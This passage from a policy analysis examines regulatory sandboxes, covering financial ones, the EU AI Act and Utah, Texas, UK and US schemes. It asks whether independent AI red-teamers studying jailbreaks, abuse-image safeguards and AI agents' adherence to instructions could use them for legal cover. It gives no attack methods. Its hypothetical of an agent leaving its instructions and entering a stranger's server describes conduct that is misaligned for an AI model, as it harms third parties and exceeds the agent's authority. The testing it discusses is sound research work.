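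Knight and Mitchell's description of the Arizona programme suggests why demand was low. A state cannot bind federal regulators, so a lender admitted in Arizona still had to worry about the CFPB. Arizona also told participants it would not give them legal advice, although the British evidence suggests advice was one of the more useful parts of the FCA's sandbox. A state sandbox for AI testers would have the same limits, and the testers would remain exposed to federal anti-hacking law.

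Arizona's experience is weak evidence about capture in either direction. Companies have little reason to fight over places in a programme that few of them want, but one or two determined companies could also influence a small programme more easily. There appears to be no independent evaluation of Arizona's programme, and no public evidence that the state changed a general financial rule because of a test. Outsiders also had little information they could use to challenge a decision. Knight and Mitchell single out Utah's financial sandbox for requiring written reasons when officials reject a company, and they mention no such duty in Arizona.

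Hawaii's sandbox more plausibly led to a rule change. The state used it for cryptocurrency companies, which had stayed away because of heavy cash-reserve requirements. In 2024 the state ended the programme and stopped requiring such companies to hold its money-transmitter licence. This benefited the whole industry, including firms that had never taken part, so the change did not privilege participants. The companies' satisfaction with the new rule does not show whether customers are better off.

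### Canada's cryptocurrency platforms

Canadian securities regulators supervised cryptocurrency trading platforms through a sandbox and then through exemptions tailored to each company. In theory, a regulator uses what it learns from sandbox tests to write a rule for everyone, but Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that the regulators kept using these exemptions long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. When he wrote in early 2025, 19 platforms were operating under them.

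The terms sometimes differed between platforms without any public explanation. Members of the public who read the terms may still not have known what the regulators expected in practice. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, although they had said publicly that it violated the terms. A consumer group that wanted to challenge this policy would have had trouble finding out what it was.

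The regulators' conditions reduced what had been the most serious danger to consumers, that a platform would steal or lose their money. But Sarro found that the regulators tended to act only on risks that resembled familiar ones in traditional finance, or after customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention. This undercuts the claim that a sandbox lets regulators anticipate problems.

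Of these cases, the one Sarro studied comes closest to showing capture by participants. Canadian regulators could have stopped the platforms from operating, but doing so might have damaged their efforts to appear friendly to innovation, according to Allen's account of Sarro's longer paper. Ontario's regulator also has a legal duty to consider innovation. A wish to please the industry could explain the leniency, but so could that duty, or the difficulty of writing rules for a market that changed every few months. Proving capture would require evidence of why officials made particular decisions, such as internal emails or a pattern of concessions after lobbying.

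### What international reviews found

The broader reviews focus on cost and usefulness. A 2019 report by a United Nations financial-inclusion office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that sandboxes were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bringing financial services to people who lack them. Regulators could answer most questions raised in connection with sandbox tests without running a live trial. Nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox needed. The World Bank and the same Cambridge centre also surveyed regulators that year, and Allen cites the results as further evidence of unexpected costs.

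The United Nations report suggested that an innovation office, which advises companies without relaxing any rules, might achieve similar results for less money. This would remove the problem of legal privilege but not the problem of information, since its officials also spend their days talking to companies. A regulator worried about capture would still need to hear from consumer groups and independent researchers.

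In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide. It stressed that agencies running AI sandboxes need technical expertise and must cooperate with one another. Allen concludes from all these reviews and the studies of fundraising that there is evidence that sandboxes benefit participants, but no evidence of how they affect regulation as a whole.

### Whether sandboxes lead to better rules

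In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), Allen accepted that giving up some consumer protection might be justified if regulators learned enough from the companies they worked with. Nobody appears to have measured whether regulators did. Canada issued exemptions instead of a general rule, and Utah has postponed its decision. Hawaii dropped a requirement, but that does not show that officials learned anything about how to protect customers.

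*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for learning from the EU's AI Act, argues that a test can improve a rule only if regulators fix their aims in advance, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a route by which findings can change guidance or law. Negative results are easy to neglect, because a company whose test failed does not want to publicise it and the agency that chose the company may feel the same way. One member of the team works at the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, so the proposal may have some influence. But it does not show that the process it describes produces better rules.

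A study could start with the rules that a sandbox relaxed. For each one, researchers would record whether the regulator later changed it for everyone, how long that took, and whether the official explanation cited the sandbox's test results. They would then check whether the same rule changed in similar jurisdictions without a sandbox. If regulators there made the same change at about the same time, the sandbox probably contributed little.

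The quality of a new rule is harder to judge. Useful measures include customers' losses, complaints that an ombudsman upheld, small firms' compliance costs, and how soon the regulator had to correct the rule. Researchers should choose these measures before seeing the results, since almost any rule will look good on at least one of them.

Two further comparisons would help detect capture. Researchers could check whether the final rule was closer to what participants had asked for or to what consumer groups and excluded competitors had asked for. This would not be conclusive, because participants are sometimes right, but a regulator that sided with them every time would need to explain why. Researchers could also compare enforcement against former participants and similar outsiders. A regulator knows more about its former participants, so it should catch more of their violations. If it punished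 them less often, and independent inspections found just as many violations among them, favouritism would be a likely explanation.

American states opened sandboxes at different times, so this sort of study could compare early and late adopters. But several states had admitted no participants years after opening, so their sandboxes could hardly have influenced any rule. A new AI sandbox could make such studies easier by letting outside researchers see its confidential records, including waivers and failed tests.

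## The first AI sandboxes and whether a researcher could use one

Every EU country must have an AI sandbox running by August 2, 2027, and Utah and Texas already have programmes. These programmes are for companies with a product to develop or sell. An outside tester can sometimes take part, usually as a company's partner, but admission does not stop the company, a prosecutor or a third party from taking legal action against the tester.

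### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, works much like product safety law. A company that supplies an AI system must show that the system meets certain requirements, and the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Articles 57 to 59 provide for sandboxes where companies work through those duties with a regulator before launch.

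Only providers and prospective providers can apply to join a sandbox. The Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, regulators must answer applications within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. Providers may apply together with "other relevant third parties". Regulators should also involve individual researchers, but as contributors to someone else's project.

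The Commission adopted detailed rules on November 10, 2026. Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, reproduces the recitals, which explain the rules' aims, in *KI-forordningen* (2026). Regulators should consider how unclear the law is for the proposed product, what they could learn, and whether the project would benefit the public. They should also consider novelty, which can include new safety measures. Rejected applicants can get reasons, see their file and appeal, which is more than Britain's financial regulator offers.

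A successful applicant agrees a sandbox plan with the regulator. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), required the plan to set out a timetable, the legal duties under examination, and a procedure for serious incidents. The draft limited sandboxes to systems that were not yet on the market or that the provider would substantially modify.

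The main benefit is protection from fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by larger providers. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators may not impose administrative fines under the Act on prospective providers who keep to the sandbox plan and follow official guidance in good faith. Authorities that enforce other laws, such as data protection law, may not impose fines under those laws either if they actively supervised the test and gave guidance. The clause mentions only prospective providers, so it is unclear whether a company that already sells the system is also protected.

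Participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to other people. The clause does not prevent a criminal charge or a claim for breach of contract.

When a project ends, the regulator writes an exit report on the tests and their results. The company can use the report as evidence of compliance but not as approval to sell the product. The report becomes public only if the company and the regulator both agree. Regulators must also publish annual reports or summaries online, covering incidents and lessons, so outsiders should learn something even when exit reports stay private.

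The European Commission's *Article 59* lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They may do this only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest, in areas such as health or transport safety, and only if anonymous or synthetic data would not work. The data must stay in an isolated environment under the prospective provider's control. An outsider testing whether a chatbot had memorised people's medical records could hardly meet these conditions.

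Experts disagree about whether an EU sandbox can relax the rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, by the law professor Deirdre Ahern, says it cannot and lists this among the reasons companies may stay away. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, write that authorities may grant temporary exemptions, for example from duties to keep documents or logs. Article 57 of the AI Act supports Ahern's reading. It requires regulators to use their discretion to support innovation, but only within the limits of the law, and it contains no general power to suspend a duty.

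### The postponed deadline and Spain's pilot

The original deadline for national sandboxes was August 2, 2026, and most governments were not going to meet it. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites Ahern's count from August 2025, in which Spain had the only working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to build one, and 16 had announced no plans.

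In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline back by a year. It also allowed the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-level sandbox. This would cover systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Most leading chatbots belong to the first group, so this sandbox would be the most relevant to jailbreak research, but the EU does not have to create it.

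Spain's government set the conditions for its pilot sandbox in a decree of November 2023, before the AI Act was final. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, used the experience to write 16 guides on subjects including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, which it published that December. Any company can read them, which partly answers the complaint that sandboxes help only the few firms they admit.

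There appears to be no public count of the flaws the Spanish pilot uncovered or the products that changed because of it. It is also unclear whether the pilot improved the guides, since officials could have written them after ordinary consultations. The participants were companies preparing to comply with the Act, so the pilot is weak evidence about how a sandbox would handle a hostile test by an outsider.

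Germany has piloted a simulated sandbox and taken part in a European pilot called EUSAiR, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator.

EU governments are also encouraging sandboxes outside AI. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they agreed on common principles for sandboxes on December 4. Such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles are not binding, and they too concern companies testing new products.

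### Utah, Texas, Britain and the SANDBOX Act

Utah and Texas run AI programmes under state law. The British and federal schemes in this table began as proposals in autumn 2025.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Relief | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI learning laboratory | The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Negotiated terms, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation | 12 months, with one extension of 12 months |
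| Texas's AI sandbox | The state's Department of Information Resources | Waivers of particular state rules | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Central government or individual regulators | Temporary changes to regulations | Undecided |
| US SANDBOX Act (bill) | The White House science office | Waivers or changes of federal regulations | Two years, renewable for up to ten in total |

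A company that wants regulatory relief in Utah negotiates a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the state. Utah had announced only a handful of these by early 2026. One was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Another let the telehealth company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for many common medicines without a doctor approving each one, though doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class.

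Mental health was also the first topic that Utah's AI office studied. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. The link between a sandbox programme and a general rule is clearer here than in the case of Arizona's financial sandbox. But the law came only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, so the office probably learned more from its consultations than from the trial.

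The Texas programme began in January 2026 under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Participants report to the state every quarter, but no list of them appears to be public. The state can waive licensing requirements and other rules, but not the Act's own bans, which include developing AI for the purpose of producing child sexual abuse material.

The Texas Act also gives companies a defence that is more relevant to adversarial research than the sandbox is. A company can avoid liability under the Act for a violation that it discovers through adversarial testing, red-teaming, or feedback from someone else. This gives companies a reason to test their own products and read reports from outsiders. But the defence protects only the company, so an outsider who found the violation by breaking the company's terms could still lose an account or face a lawsuit, even if the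 report saved the company from a penalty.

The British government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and invited evidence until early January 2026. It suggested starting in fields such as health care, professional services, transport and robotics, and said it would not relax protections for consumers, safety, fundamental rights or intellectual property. The lab had no participants or results at that stage. It is separate from the country's scheme for authorised testers of abuse imagery.

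Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, which he chairs, and does not appear to have become law. Under the bill, applicants would have to identify their products' risks and explain how they would limit them. The bill fits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Buscemi and colleagues note supports sandboxes overseen by agencies such as the SEC and the Food and Drug Administration. Supporters argue that regulations written before modern AI can block useful products, and that American companies will lose ground to Chinese rivals while agencies revise those rules.

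Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, object that the public would bear the risks of these experiments. The bill would also let the White House office overrule an agency that refused a waiver, although the agency would usually know more about the danger. This is a serious weakness, because agencies that expect to be overruled may stop refusing. Supporters have a fair point about outdated rules, but ten years, which a waiver can last, is too long for a test. The waivers would cover only regulations that federal agencies administer, not hacking statutes or terms of service.

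### Why sandbox relief does not fit researchers

Sandboxes relieve companies of duties they owe to a regulator, and most researchers do not owe such duties. A researcher who sends hostile prompts to a chatbot has not put it on the market, so protection from the AI Act's fines for providers does little for them. They have more to fear from the chatbot's developer, a prosecutor or the owner of another system, and a sandbox plan binds none of these unless they agree to it.

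EU sandboxes are also meant for systems that have not yet reached the market, while independent researchers mostly test products the public is already using. Many of the flaws they look for appear only after a company connects a model to new tools or large numbers of people start experimenting with it.

A start-up that sells an AI tool for automated red-teaming would fit better, because it is the provider of its own product. It could enter a sandbox to find out which duties apply to the tool. But its right to use the tool on another company's chatbot would still depend on that company.

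### The research exemption

The AI Act also has an exemption for research, which a tester could easily mistake for a safe harbor. Article 2(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing on systems before they reach the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

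The Act therefore probably doesn't apply to a university team that builds a model to attack other models and uses it only in its own experiments. It does apply to a commercial chatbot because, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI systems that weren't developed solely for research remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

Researchers can also fall under the Act by publishing their work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act's drafters did not account for how commonly researchers post material on platforms like GitHub alongside their papers. If a team removed a model's safeguards for an experiment and then posted the altered model so that others could check the results, a regulator could argue that the team had supplied it to the public.

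Even a researcher who clearly qualifies is exempt only from the AI Act, not from a developer's terms of service or national hacking laws. The same recital says that research should comply with applicable EU law.

### Projects A, B and C in a sandbox

The researcher in Project A, who studies jailbreaks through a paid account, could not enter an EU sandbox alone. If the AI Office opened its own sandbox and the developer wanted to test a major change to the chatbot, the developer could apply and name the researcher as a partner. The researcher could then attack the system with permission. But the developer could give that permission without a sandbox, and the regulator could not give it if the developer refused.

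In Utah or Texas, the researcher would have to identify a state rule that hinders the project. An ordinary jailbreak study probably faces no such rule, so the state would have nothing useful to waive.

The July amendments to the AI Act matter more to Project B, in which a child-protection group tests an image model for abuse material. They ban supplying AI systems intended to produce such material or lacking reasonable safeguards against it, and they ban using any system to produce it. A recital says the ban should not prevent red-teaming to check whether a system complies, but this applies only where national law already provides a defence for people who act with a legal right.

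The group would therefore have to check the criminal law of its own country. If that law had no suitable defence, joining a sandbox would not provide one, because Article 57 protects participants from administrative fines but not from prosecution. A sandbox regulator could at least point out the gap to the justice ministry. A Texas waiver would not help either, because federal law bans the images.

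Project C, in which a university team tests whether an AI agent stays within its instructions, fits a sandbox best if the team built the agent and plans to release it. The team would then be a prospective provider and could agree a plan for testing in real-world conditions. If the agent entered a stranger's server, the team could avoid a fine under the AI Act but would still be liable for the damage. The plan might help the team show it had taken reasonable care, but the server's owner could also cite it as proof the team had foreseen an intrusion.

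If the team built the agent only for research, the Act might not apply to it, and the team would have less need for protection from fines. If another company made the agent, that company would have to lead the application.

Texas could give the team up to three years of relief from particular state rules, and Utah could promise it time to correct a violation. Neither state could protect the team from a lawsuit or prosecution under the CFAA.

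### A sandbox joined by testers

European regulators could admit testers alongside companies without new legislation, because Article 58 already allows joint applications. Buscemi and colleagues describe a possible starting point. They divide a sandbox project into 29 activities and outline a basic version, in which the regulator gives legal guidance, and an extended version that adds technical tests. Research centres or private firms could run those tests as independent evaluators, but could not certify the product.

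For adversarial research, the plan would also have to list the permitted attacks and include the company's promise not to sue the testers or close their accounts. That promise would be much the same as in an ordinary safe harbor, except that a regulator would be there to notice if the company broke it.

The company can keep the exit report private and the tester has no say, so the regulator should settle before the test what the tester may publish and when. The testers' independence would depend on who chose them. If the company brought its own, this would be ordinary contracted testing observed by an official. The regulator could choose and pay them instead, which would also reduce the risk of capture. However, testers who hoped for another invitation might test less rigorously if the regulator wanted the project to succeed.

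### Compulsory access for outside testers

A stricter sandbox would admit a company only if it let outside testers attack its system for as long as the regulatory relief lasted. The company could exclude a tester for breaking the rules but not for finding something embarrassing. This would protect testers' independence better than a joint application would. Most testers would need only the access that customers have, so they would see few trade secrets, and those who needed more could work on the company's own machines. Testers would send their findings directly to the regulator, making them harder for an official sympathetic to the company to overlook.

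The main difficulty with compulsory testing is that companies can stay out of the sandbox. Ahern already lists confidentiality, the lack of relaxed rules and the lack of any presumption that a participant complies with the Act as reasons for companies to avoid the EU's sandboxes. Compulsory testing would add another. It makes more sense where companies have a lot to gain from regulatory relief. Doctronic had a strong reason to accept conditions in Utah because it wanted to do something that normally requires a doctor. A company seeking years of federal waivers under the SANDBOX Act would also be in a weak position to object, and Congress could add a testing condition to the bill.

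The EU has another way to reach companies that stay out of sandboxes. Under the July amendments, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to give access to their AI systems, and it can appoint independent outside experts to help. Those experts would not depend on a developer's goodwill for access. But the AI Office chooses them, and it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an academic could not count on publishing the results. This power could bring skilled testers into enforcement, but it would not protect their own research.

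### A government-run testing facility

A government could also open a facility where approved researchers test models on secure machines. This would suit Project B, because lawmakers could authorise abuse-image tests at one site, under one set of safeguards, instead of at every charity that wanted to run them. It would also suit Project C if it offered imitation websites and servers for agents to attack. The Commission's new rules encourage sandbox regulators to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to it, so a European facility might be able to build on that infrastructure.

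Illegal images and dangerous instructions could stay in the building. But companies would hesitate to hand over copies of their most valuable models, and a single site holding several of them would attract spies. A secure connection to each company's own servers would reduce that risk, though the company could then see what the testers were doing.

Researchers at the facility would be independent of developers but not of the government, which might want to suppress a finding that embarrassed a ministry or a company it was trying to attract. They would need a written right to publish, with a short delay for fixes and a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. Developers could also capture the facility if it relied on their voluntary cooperation, because a company could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat.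 Without one, the facility could at least name the companies that refused access.

Places would be limited, so the facility should reserve some for unaffiliated researchers, whom a selection panel might otherwise pass over for well-known laboratories. Project A does not belong in the facility because its researcher needs to test the same chatbot the public uses, from an ordinary account that the developer has agreed not to close.
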